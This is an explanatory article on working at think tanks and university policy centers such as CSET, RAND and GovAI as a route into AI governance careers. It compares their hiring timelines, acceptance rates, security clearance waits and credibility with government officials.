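# Think tanks and university policy centers as a route into AI governance

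## Think tanks, policy centers and the routes into AI governance

AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Governments make the binding decisions, as legislatures pass statutes, agencies write rules and ministries negotiate with one another. Much of the preparatory thinking happens outside government, at think tanks and university policy centers, whose researchers draft proposals, brief officials, testify at hearings and publish reports.

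Someone who wants to work in AI governance can apply directly for a government job, or can take a research post at a think tank or university policy center, a middle route between academia and government, and decide later whether to move. Career advisers in the field often recommend the research post, saying that governments hire slowly and listen to people with a track record. Whether this is good advice depends largely on what these organizations are like and which government jobs the person wants.

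### What counts as a think tank

A think tank is an organization that produces research and advice meant to influence public policy. Scholars have never agreed on much more than that. In *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, a chapter of the book *The Fifth Estate*, James McGann notes that the broadest definition, any institution that does policy research and gives advice, also covers many interest groups and the Food and Drug Administration. Narrower definitions exclude too much. Requiring independence from government money, for example, would rule out RAND, the most famous think tank. McGann includes organizations with ties to a university, a party or a government, as long as they are permanent bodies and not ad hoc commissions.

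On that reading, a university policy center, meaning a research unit inside a university that writes for policymakers, is one kind of think tank. The Hoover Institution at Stanford is an old and well-known example. By McGann's count, more than half of all think tanks are affiliated with a university, though this is more common outside the United States. Unlike an ordinary academic department, such a center exists to change policy. A good paper that no official reads is therefore something of a failure by the field's standards.

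The usual division of think tanks into three types comes from the political scientist Kent Weaver. A "university without students", in Weaver's phrase, relies on academics, lives mainly on private money and produces book-length studies. The Brookings Institution in Washington is the standard example. A contract researcher, such as RAND, also relies on academics and values objectivity, but the government agency that pays for a study largely chooses the question. The agency usually receives a short report, which it may decide never to release. An advocacy think tank, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation, does little original research. Its staff repackage existing work to support a political position and promote it aggressively, which McGann thinks often gives advocacy think tanks more influence with policymakers than the scholarly organizations have.

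The type of think tank a newcomer joins affects her work and reputation. A researcher at a university without students can usually choose a topic, put her name on the result and show it to anyone. A contract researcher may do work that an agency values highly but nobody else ever sees. An advocacy researcher makes friends in one party and probably gets a bad reputation in the other.

Few organizations fit one type exactly, and the labels are used loosely. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists CSET and RAND as think tanks and GovAI as a research nonprofit, but GovAI calls itself a think tank. CSET and GovAI are closest to the university-without-students type, since philanthropy funds most of their work and their own researchers shape the agenda, but they write reports and briefs more often than books.

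### CSET, RAND and GovAI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in early 2019. It is a unit of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with no separate corporate existence. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. When Open Philanthropy enlarged its grant by $42 million, CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million. That period is now over, and the donor list in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) looks rather different. Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, each gave at least $1 million in 2025. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation were among those who gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums. Coefficient Giving does not appear on the list. (Whether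 such donors damage a center's standing is a matter of dispute, and belongs with the question of credibility.)

CSET has stayed about the same size for years. It had more than 50 full-time staff when it announced the enlarged grant, and in July 2026 its *Our Team* page listed 49 resident staff and seven outside fellows and affiliates. Helen Toner, who helped found the center, replaced Dewey Murdick as its head in September 2025. She was interim director at first, but by July 2026 her title no longer included "interim".

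CSET's research posts are salaried jobs at several levels of seniority. In *Research Analysts*, a 2026 advertisement for the most junior level, the center asked for a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience of research and policy analysis, and offered $72,000 to $80,000 a year. Analysts review literature, build datasets, co-write reports under supervision and help to prepare briefings. For the next level, *Research Fellow Applications* called for a graduate degree or five years of relevant work, and offered $100,000 to $120,000. Fellows lead projects and brief policymakers in person. In September 2026 the center was also looking for someone to run its work on military and security uses of AI. *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* lists meeting funders and managing researchers among the duties. CSET would not sponsor work visas for the analyst or fellow posts, so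 they are open only to people who can already work in the United States.

RAND is much older and about forty times larger. It grew out of a research project for the US Army Air Forces after the Second World War and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948. It is based in Santa Monica, California, and has subsidiaries in Europe and Australia. In the year to September 2025, it took in $555.7 million, including investment gains, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of that, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American share. Gifts, however, nearly tripled in one year, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million.

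RAND depends on federal money, but its jobs are not secure. It had 2,396 employees in 2023 and laid off more than 11% of its workforce in October 2025, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, a digest of press coverage. A spokesman confirmed the layoffs without giving a reason. If headcount had not changed between 2023 and the layoffs, roughly 2,100 people remained.

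Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, is RAND's president and chief executive. Much of RAND is organized into divisions that serve particular parts of government, including Project AIR FORCE, the Arroyo Center for the Army and a homeland security division, according to its *Leadership* page. Another division, Global and Emerging Risks, does much of the work on advanced AI. Researchers hold titles such as policy researcher, senior policy researcher or engineer, and some also teach at RAND's graduate school, which awards doctorates in policy analysis. Depending on the post, a researcher may spend a year on a question set by the Air Force or work on AI risk with a donor's money.

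The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Yale University in 2016, later settled in Oxford, and moved its British office to London in April 2025. It is now independent of any university and has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption for charities. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists its main institutional donors as Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Spending nearly doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million, and full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40, with six more due in January 2026. Ben Garfinkel is executive director, and Toner sits on the board.

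GovAI now aims most of its growth at Washington, where it ran its first fellowship in October 2025. When it advertised for a *DC Chief of Staff* in the summer of 2026, it had six researchers on American policy, hoped to have "potentially" dozens of staff, and had not yet filled the post of Head of US Policy.

Most of GovAI's positions for newcomers are short. Its seasonal fellowship lasts three months, and each fellow completes a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people in the field. Research Scholars stay for a year, and GovAI had 15 in 2025. A few scholars go on to longer appointments as Research Fellows. GovAI also arranges secondments, in which a staff member temporarily does an official's work at a public body while GovAI keeps her post for her. In 2025 it seconded staff to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the Organisation for Economic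 Co-operation and Development.

### Government jobs and security clearances

"Going into government" covers several jobs, which differ greatly in the United States. Career civil servants are hired through a nonpartisan process and keep their posts when the presidency changes hands. Most federal employees are career civil servants, including most of the technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. Their strength is that they know how a rule came about and will be there to apply it. Their job security weakened in January 2025, when President Trump signed an order meant to make career staff in policy-influencing posts easier to dismiss.

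An administration chooses its political appointees, and they normally leave when it does. There are about 4,000 such positions, from young special assistants, who don't need Senate confirmation, up to cabinet secretaries, who do. Senior appointees can set the direction of policy in a way that few career officials can, but they may have only two or three years to do it.

Congressional staffers work for a member of the House or Senate, or for a committee. They draft bills, prepare hearings, meet lobbyists and researchers, and advise members on how to vote. Legislators can hire and dismiss their personal staff largely at will, and those jobs usually end if the legislator loses their seat. Congress also has a permanent, nonpartisan research staff in the Congressional Research Service, which McGann counts as a think tank within government.

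These differences affect how much a think tank post helps an applicant. An administration fills its senior posts largely on the basis of reputation, political loyalty and personal connections, all of which a researcher in Washington can acquire. An agency has to assess candidates for career posts against written criteria, and a well-received report may count for little if the criteria do not mention similar work. In a congressional office, the chief of staff's opinion can be enough to decide who is hired.

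Some of these jobs also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants it after a background investigation that covers areas including a person's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. The three levels are confidential, secret and top secret, and the most sensitive intelligence requires further approval. People can't apply for a clearance on their own; an agency or government contractor must sponsor them for a job that needs one, and they must almost always be US citizens. Even with a clearance, an official may see only the classified information her duties require.

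People outside government can also hold security clearances. Some RAND researchers have them because RAND does classified work under contract. Much policy research doesn't require a clearance. For a 2025 report on the Chinese military's use of AI, for example, CSET's researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 contract awards from China's procurement records. But researchers without a clearance cannot know what classified material the officials they meet have read.

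### Four claims for the middle route

80,000 Hours makes the usual case for starting outside government by telling CSET's history. The center's researchers studied export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers cared about AI, so they had expertise ready when the government wanted it a few years later. They testified to Congress, the press cited their reports, and the founding director became an adviser to the president. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has also paid for much of the work at CSET and GovAI. The case combines at least four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

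One claim is that a newcomer can get a research post and start doing useful work sooner than she could get a comparable job in government. This claim has to be judged on the odds of being hired as well as the time from application to first day, since a short hiring process is little help to applicants who don't get the job.

One claim is that a post at a think tank or university policy center makes officials more inclined to listen to a researcher. This might be because she learns more in the job, because the name of Georgetown or RAND gives her credibility, or because she meets the right people. The reason matters because she keeps her expertise when she changes jobs but mostly loses the benefit of the institution's name.

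The stepping-stone claim is that a research post makes a later government job more likely, earlier or more senior than it would otherwise have been. Many former researchers now work in government, but that alone does not support the claim, because the same people might have done as well by another path. CSET has at times made a move into government part of its fellowship's design. An older notice for its research fellows, posted on the website On Think Tanks, said that they were "encouraged to enter public service" when the fellowship ended. The 2026 fellow notice has no such line.

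Finally, the post may substitute for a government job, since a researcher can influence policy from outside. The test is then whether the work changed laws, rules or decisions. 80,000 Hours concedes that this is usually hard to establish, even after a policy has passed.

Speed and credibility help both people who want to move into government and people who want to stay out. But the claim that think tank work is a stepping stone to government can conflict with the claim that it is a substitute for it. Suppose a researcher at CSET writes a memo on chip exports and a Senate committee puts her proposal into a bill. The committee now has a good reason to hire her, but she has a good reason to refuse, since she has just learned that she can change a bill from her current job, where she has more freedom to choose her next subject. The better she is at outside work, the more she and her employer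 lose if she leaves. This makes career records hard to interpret. If few researchers at a center go into government, the center may be a poor stepping stone, or its researchers may have found that they don't need to go.

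## How quickly they hire and how few applicants get in

People who say that research organizations hire faster than governments may mean that applicants wait less time for a decision, start work sooner after it, need less preparation before employers take them seriously, or get an offer after fewer attempts. An employer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. GovAI, for instance, promises a decision within weeks for one of its posts, but it accepts fewer than one in 200 fellowship applications.

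Research organizations publish application calendars and occasionally application counts, while the US government publishes average hiring times that lump AI policy jobs together with everything else agencies hire for. This allows only a rough comparison, but it is enough to show that getting into a research organization is often slow.

### From application to first day

GovAI gives the shortest timeline for hiring. When it was recruiting an Entrepreneur-in-Residence in autumn 2026, it aimed to answer promising applicants within two weeks and to reach a final decision within six weeks of the first conversation. It considers candidates for the post as they apply. The post is unusual, though, because it offers a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money to someone who wants to start a new organization or project in AI governance, and few newcomers are in that position.

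Most newcomers apply for fellowships, which run on a fixed schedule. For its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, GovAI began with written applications and, for some candidates, a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. It scheduled a paid work test for August 2026, interviews and reference checks for September, and final decisions for October. The fellowship starts on 18 January 2027, about five months after the work test, and pays $21,000 for twelve weeks. Candidates can tell GovAI if they need an answer by a particular date, but this doesn't bring the start date forward. The wait for the summer fellowships is longer. Applications closed on 22 November 2026, and the fellows start on 7 June 2027, about six and a half months later.

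The Horizon Fellowship takes even longer. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, selects people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, pays their salaries and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks in Washington. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students, applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Part-time training runs from January to March, and fellows can keep their current jobs or studies during it. They interview with possible hosts in April and May, and most begin work in the summer, nine months to a year after the application deadline.

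Horizon also runs a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. The call, carried by the listings site Opportunity Desk, had a deadline of 22 July 2026. But Horizon wants people with government or policy experience, which rules out most newcomers.

There seem to be no published hiring times for salaried research jobs at CSET and RAND, which are the jobs most like ordinary government ones. There also seem to be none for nonprofits that do technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Those nonprofits tend to test programming and machine-learning skills, so they are a realistic alternative mainly for applicants with a technical background. If research organizations do hire quickly, they probably do so for jobs like these, where a manager can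 interview as soon as a suitable person applies. That is a guess, and the advice to start outside government depends on it rather heavily.

Federal agencies have a reputation for hiring slowly. They took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM's target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, divides the 101 days into an average of 55 from a manager's request to an accepted offer and 46 more until the new employee starts. The average for fiscal 2023 was four days longer than the average for 2021, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

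Even so, 101 days is less than the wait for any of the fellowships.

| Route | Application to decision | Decision to first day | Whole wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Entrepreneur-in-Residence | Within 6 weeks of first conversation | No date given | No date given |
| GovAI winter fellowship, Washington, 2027 | August work test to October decision | 11 to 15 weeks | About 5 months from work test |
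| GovAI summer fellowships, 2027 | No date given | No date given | 28 weeks from deadline |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 | About 3 months from deadline | 6 to 9 months | 9 to 12 months from deadline |
| Average federal hire, fiscal 2024 | 55 days from manager's request | 46 days | 101 days from manager's request |

The hiring times are counted from different starting points, which mostly makes the agencies look slower by comparison. In OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*, the count begins when an agency confirms that a manager needs to hire someone, before it advertises the job, so a successful applicant waits less than 101 days on average. But the average covers only the jobs that agencies filled, across hundreds of occupations. An unusual post in AI policy may well take longer to fill than one an agency fills every month.

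Agencies do not always record hiring times carefully. The journalist Sean Newhouse (2026) reported in *The watchdog gets watched* on a case at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's inspector general found that the agency had left certain data out of its time-to-hire calculations for fiscal 2024 and had been inconsistent about when the hiring process began.

Judging by the calendars, research organizations do not hire faster than the government, at least for fellowships. A better argument for research organizations is that they kept recruiting in a year when most of the government did not.

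### The hiring freeze and its aftermath

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze* covers the later extension to 15 October 2025. FedManager's *Federal Hiring Freeze Extended; OPM Deemphasizes Essay Importance in Hiring* notes that the freeze had exceptions. Agencies could still fill posts in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, and the administration could still bring in political appointees. A researcher with the right connections could therefore enter government during the freeze, but a graduate looking for a first career post at a civilian agency usually could not.

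On the day the freeze was due to end, Trump signed another order to keep hiring low. An order from earlier in the year had already limited agencies to one hire for every four departures, and they stayed under that limit. In 2025, about 317,000 people left federal service and about 68,000 joined, according to OPM totals in FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015* reports that the government had 2.08 million civilian employees by January 2026, the fewest since 2015.

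For comparison, the government typically hires more than 350,000 people a year, according to FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. The two totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of job, but a drop to about a fifth of the usual number is too large for that difference to explain.

Trump also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program in February 2025. It was the best-known way for people with new graduate degrees to enter the civil service, placing them in agencies for two years and often leading to a permanent post. These graduates are also the people most likely to be choosing between an agency and a place like CSET, so ending the program removed one of the main alternatives to the research route.

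The administration then changed direction. In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which aims to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year placements in agencies. Fortune (2026) described the new recruiting as a departure from the earlier cuts, which had fallen particularly on entry-level staff. In August Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* that the government had set a goal for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers. By November OPM's director and the transportation secretary were urging students at Texas Christian University to consider federal careers. But Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* that young workers were losing interest in such careers, which might improve the odds for those who do apply.

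Tech Force could make government much easier to enter for people with technical skills, depending on what happens after applicants are screened. It is an example of pooled hiring, in which OPM or a lead agency advertises once, assesses everyone once and produces a ranked list of qualified candidates, known as a shared certificate. Any participating agency can then hire from the list without starting its own search. Under President Biden, OPM and seven agencies successfully used this method to hire about 5,000 people to carry out new infrastructure laws, and the Agriculture Department hired 39 human resources specialists from one list.

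Candidates on the list still need an offer from an agency. The FAS article, by a former White House budget office official who worked on pooled hiring, describes many candidates who passed the assessment and then heard nothing. Each agency arranges its own interviews and makes offers in its own time. OPM's rules require an agency that uses another agency's list to check that the original assessment suits its job, and some agencies ended up screening everyone two or three times. Others asked for candidates and then changed their plans. Many hiring managers never learned that a list existed, or needed someone else's permission to open it. Some candidates stayed on a list until it expired. Tech Force has more support from senior officials than earlier efforts had, and the author sees early signs of success, but agencies still select and hire separately.

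### Waiting for a security clearance

A job that needs a security clearance adds another wait for the paperwork, the background investigation and the final decision. The latest times are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting. From January to March 2026, the whole process took an average of 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those that require Top Secret clearances, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those that require Secret clearances. The targets are 75 and 40 days.

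These times are much shorter than they were. The high-risk average was 220 days in the summer of 2025, and GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances had been taking increasingly long since fiscal 2022. But the number of pending investigations began to rise again in the spring of 2026, and the council warned that this might slow processing.

The end-to-end averages also leave out the slowest 10% of cases, following a custom Congress set in 2004. The council has begun to count every case, but only for the investigation stage. Between April and June 2026, the high-risk average for that stage was 67 days by the old method and 82 days by the new one, so the slowest tenth must have waited far longer than the rest. Someone who has studied abroad for years and has many foreign contacts gives investigators more to check, and may well be in that tenth.

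Most people can start work before the clearance process ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. An agency can make a preliminary determination by checking the forms, the fingerprints and a few informative records and accepting a small risk. In the spring of 2026 this took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 days for moderate-risk ones. Only about half of agencies had recently supplied such data, so the true share who start early might be somewhat different. A new official may spend her first months on the unclassified part of her job while she waits for clearance.

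Clearances for contractors' staff have taken longer. ClearanceJobs (2026), a job site for people with clearances, reported that Top Secret clearances averaged 227 days and Secret clearances 156 in the last three months of 2025, again for the fastest 90% of cases. Across the executive branch in the same months, high-risk cases averaged 205 days and moderate-risk cases 92.

RAND is one such contractor, but much of its AI work does not require a clearance, so a job there may not come with one. A newcomer who does get a clearance may save time later, an advantage few other think tanks can offer. The Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department, takes up to two days to accept someone who moves within the department at the same or a lower level of trust.

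### What applicants need before they apply

The stated requirements for newcomers are very low. GovAI has no strict degree requirement for its Washington fellowship and welcomes promising undergraduates. Horizon does not ask for policy experience and says it values abilities and knowledge above credentials. CSET is stricter, even for its most junior research post.

Applicants who meet the formal requirements may still be years away from an offer. Horizon says competitive candidates have generally shown some expertise in their technology, through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or serious self-study. GovAI looks for clear writing and good judgment about which policy questions are worth pursuing, or signs that a candidate could develop these skills. A computer science student who has never written a policy memo can apply now, but she would probably do better after a year of writing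 them.

Some programs provide this preparation. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises a nine-month online program for which applications closed in June 2026. If Horizon kept to the same calendar, someone who finished the program in May 2027 and only then applied for the Horizon Fellowship would start work in the summer of 2028, about two years after applying to the accelerator. It would be sensible to apply for other posts in the meantime, which could shorten the wait. Hiring statistics don't include this preparation, although it is the longest part of the route for many newcomers.

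Preparing for a federal application used to mean learning how federal hiring works. About 90% of openly advertised federal jobs relied solely on a résumé review by human resources staff and a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills, according to the FAS process map. In the FAS article on pooled hiring, the Defense Department initially rejects a nationally recognized programmer because the résumé lacks the expected keywords. Applicants who understood the system, meanwhile, could rate themselves as experts in every skill.

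OPM wants agencies to replace the questionnaires with tests of what applicants can do. Agencies used such tests for about 20% of positions in fiscal 2024, and OPM's targets are 75% for 2026 and 100% for 2027. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) also tells agencies to drop unnecessary degree requirements. If agencies comply, someone who has spent a year analyzing chip exports at a think tank should find it easier to show that she is qualified, but she would also face more competition from capable people without her credentials.

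Citizenship can matter more than how quickly a think tank hires or how few applicants it accepts. GovAI accepts applications for its London fellowships from anywhere in the world, but its Washington fellowship and CSET's research posts are open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Horizon fellows must also be eligible to work in the country, according to a notice at Rutgers. A permanent resident can meet all these conditions but is still barred from most career civil service jobs and almost all jobs that require a clearance. Even if think tanks hire slowly, they may be her only way to work on American policy until she becomes a citizen.

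### The odds of an offer

According to its annual report, GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, an acceptance rate of about 0.45%, or one place for every 222 applications. The director's introduction to the report puts the number of participants at 74, which would make the rate about 0.41%. The report doesn't explain the difference.

Neither figure is exact. The fellows who arrived in January 2025 must have applied in 2024, and some of the people who applied in 2025 were presumably hoping for a place in 2026. Some people apply more than once, so the share of people who get in is higher than the share of applications that succeed. Candidates also turn places down, so GovAI may make more offers than it has fellows. None of this would bring the rate close to 5%.

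In 2024, GovAI received 9,700 applications for about 36 places, an acceptance rate of about 0.37%. Applications nearly doubled the next year, but the rate rose slightly because GovAI more than doubled its places, to 81. It planned for around 100 seasonal fellows in 2026. If applications had doubled again, the rate would have fallen below 0.3%.

The federal government seems to accept a larger share of applications. In a typical year it processes more than 22 million applications for about 350,000 hires, according to FAS, so about 1.6% of applications succeed. But that figure covers jobs of every kind, and 2025 was far from typical. The rate for AI policy jobs could be much higher or much lower.

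What does 0.45% mean for someone who keeps applying? Suppose that every application has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single application fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* applications all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one offer is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.0045 and *n* = 10, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.9955^10, or about 4%. The applicant would need 154 attempts to have an even chance. GovAI runs two fellowship rounds a year in London and two in Washington, so applying to all four each year, she would need about 38 years. With *p* = 0.05, ten attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and 14 are enough for an even chance.

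The calculation is correct, but 0.45% is a poor estimate of almost any individual applicant's chances. GovAI's fellowships are open to people with no degree and no experience, and the London ones are open to people in any country, so they attract many applicants who are unlikely to get in. These applicants lower the average but do little to reduce a strong candidate's chances.

An invented example shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose that 900 of the 18,000 applications come from strong candidates who each have an 8% chance, and that each of the other 17,100 has a chance of about 0.05%. GovAI would take 72 fellows from the strong group and 9 from the rest, so it would still have 81 fellows and an acceptance rate of 0.45%. But after ten attempts, a strong candidate would have a 57% chance of at least one offer, and anyone else would have a chance of about 0.5%. Nobody in the example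 has the 4% chance that the simple calculation gives. The average across both groups is also lower, at 3.3%, because some of the offers would go to strong candidates who had already had one.

The attempts aren't independent, either. GovAI, Horizon and CSET all want people who write clearly and know something about policy or technology, so a candidate rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. Each rejection is also evidence that she isn't a strong candidate. In the invented example, an applicant who has no idea which group she belongs to should start with a 5% chance of being strong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, ten rejections lower that to about 2%. Her chance of success on the eleventh attempt is then about 0.23%, half of what it was on the first.

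The stage at which an applicant is rejected matters a lot. Someone who fails ten times at the written application should probably change something before applying again. Someone who has twice reached the interview and lost out has good reason to continue, because she got further than most applicants and her own *p* is likely to be far above average. She can also raise it between attempts by publishing something or getting better at work tests. Applying for different kinds of job can help too, since a congressional office and a technical research group look for different things, and a rejection from one is weak evidence about her chances with the other.

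The low odds of acceptance delay a typical applicant much more than the hiring process does. If she needs three annual rounds to get a fellowship, it hardly matters whether each decision takes six weeks or three months.

### Applicants who bring their own funding

An organization may want to hire a candidate but have no money to pay her. Some applicants get around this by bringing outside funding for their salary. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, pays fellows while their host organizations direct their work. Base pay for 2027 is $78,000 a year for junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate. Fellows with more experience or a doctorate receive $130,000, and senior fellows receive at least $190,000.

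Hosts seem to like the arrangement: most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. That rate counts only people Horizon has already chosen, so it can easily mislead applicants. The difficult part is getting selected by Horizon, which involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test.

Outside funding also gets people into government. Horizon's fellows have worked at the Commerce and State Departments and for the Senate Commerce Committee. Because Horizon pays them, their hosts don't need a vacant salaried post. However, junior fellows, who have the least experience, can go only to think tanks, for six months at first, while the others can choose an agency or Congress and start with twelve. For someone just out of college, Horizon leads to the same kind of employer as applying directly to a think tank, but with a good deal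 of help and better pay than some think tanks offer. The money lasts two years at most, and after that the host has to fund her salary or she has to find another job.

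## What makes a researcher credible to governments

Advisers who recommend research posts often say that the job gives a newcomer credibility with officials, which can mean several things. An official may read her paper because it comes from RAND, because she knows more about chip exports than anyone in his office, or because she helped him with a difficult problem last spring. But he may also refuse to meet her because his boss dislikes her employer.

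### Four kinds of credibility

An employer's name helps a researcher from the first day, before she has done any work there. A Senate staffer will probably read a little further into an email from a new CSET analyst with a Georgetown address than into one from an unknown graduate student. How much the name helps depends on the audience. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, some AI policy credentials impress technology specialists but carry less weight in the rest of Washington.

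A personal record of expertise, made up of reports, datasets, testimony and articles under the researcher's own name, takes longer to build. Think tanks and university centers are among the few employers that will pay someone to study one subject for a year and publish the results, but their junior posts are often less suited to building a record. At some think tanks, research assistants write articles that appear under a senior scholar's name alone. The Council on Foreign Relations once advertised for a research associate whose duties, besides research, included scheduling a senior fellow's appointments, handling phone calls, arranging travel and tracking budgets. Government offices value people who do such work well, but after two years of it a researcher may have a famous employer and no publications. She can check for this before accepting a junior post by looking up what the last few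 people in it published.

A researcher earns a particular official's trust by getting things right and keeping quiet when asked. She can do this without a famous employer or a long list of publications, and plenty of professors who have both don't know a single official. A research post helps by giving her reasons to meet officials, at briefings and workshops, and time to follow up.

A researcher is politically acceptable when the people in power are willing to be seen taking her advice. This depends mostly on things she doesn't control, such as who funds her employer and which party won the last election. She can gain or lose acceptability because of her employer's standing with them. Even an excellent report won't help much with an official who has orders not to meet her.

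### Short memos about other people's problems

Todd Moss was a deputy assistant secretary of state for African affairs. At the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, he helped draw up the plan for what became the US Development Finance Corporation. He now runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works to end energy poverty. In *How to shape policy from outside government*, an interview published by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, Moss explains that most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos. He writes each memo to get one person to do a particular thing, and never publishes it.

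Moss learned the value of short documents while working in government. As a think tank researcher, he had used regression tables to study how economic growth related to other features of countries. At the State Department, he never saw a regression table. He worked from a stream of summaries, usually a page or less, of the minimum he needed to know, what was credible and how to reach a decision. When he returned to think tanks, he stopped running those regressions. He thought plenty of good analysis already existed, but officials couldn't use it until someone translated it for them.

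A private memo also lets the official adopt the idea as his own, which Moss wants. It protects the relationship too, since a researcher who talks too publicly about a private exchange can permanently lose access to the official.

In Moss's account, a researcher also gains credibility by finding a problem that bothers officials, but that they can't solve and perhaps can't even talk about, and working on it from outside government. Academics tend to pick questions that will lead to publications. But an official has a couple of urgent questions, and a report on anything else is irrelevant to him, however good it is. A memo about his own problem shows that the writer has listened to him, which a long report for a general audience can't easily do.

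The plan for the finance corporation shows how this kind of trust develops. Moss and his colleague Ben Leo took it to Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. At the first meeting Corker stood up, called it a terrible idea and told them why. They came back with answers to his objections, and the plan changed a good deal over the course of their discussions. By the third conversation Corker's aide was suggesting improvements. Moss thinks this could only have happened in private, where nobody had a public position to defend.

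This is one man's account of his own work, mostly in energy and development, and Moss says the failure rate is huge. As a former State Department official, he could also get a meeting with a Senate chairman, which a research assistant usually can't. A newcomer who writes only private memos may win the trust of the people who read them, but she can't show them to her next employer. She probably needs a few good public reports as well, so that strangers can see she knows the subject. Moss publishes a fair amount himself, mainly to build his network, and he accepts that a very detailed report may be useful to someone revising nuclear safety rules.

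### Three years in Congress

80,000 Hours recommends several think tanks, but it judges that three years on a congressional staff often signal deeper and more practical knowledge of policy and politics than the same time at a think tank. It gives no data for this, though the claim is plausible. Staffers watch legislators bargain over bills, and their job requires them to get to know other offices, committees and lobbyists. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

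A staffer therefore tends to leave the job trusted by many people, while a researcher tends to leave with more published work. Their relative value depends on the employer. A committee that needs someone to steer an AI bill through the Senate should probably prefer the former staffer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, might well prefer someone who has spent three years publishing on how to evaluate them.

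Congress has its own drawbacks for a newcomer. An intern who cares about AI may spend much of her time answering the phone, entry-level pay is notoriously low, and most staffers cover a wide range of subjects. Staffers also have to choose a party, and few switch later. Many junior staffers worked at think tanks before coming to Congress.

### Open Philanthropy and the fellows

The best-known attack on the standing of AI policy researchers is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). It concerned Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Through Horizon, it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader,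 Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $15.5 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity, and Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend it.

Some critics saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program did not exist to pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money was the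 motive and said that regulating the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

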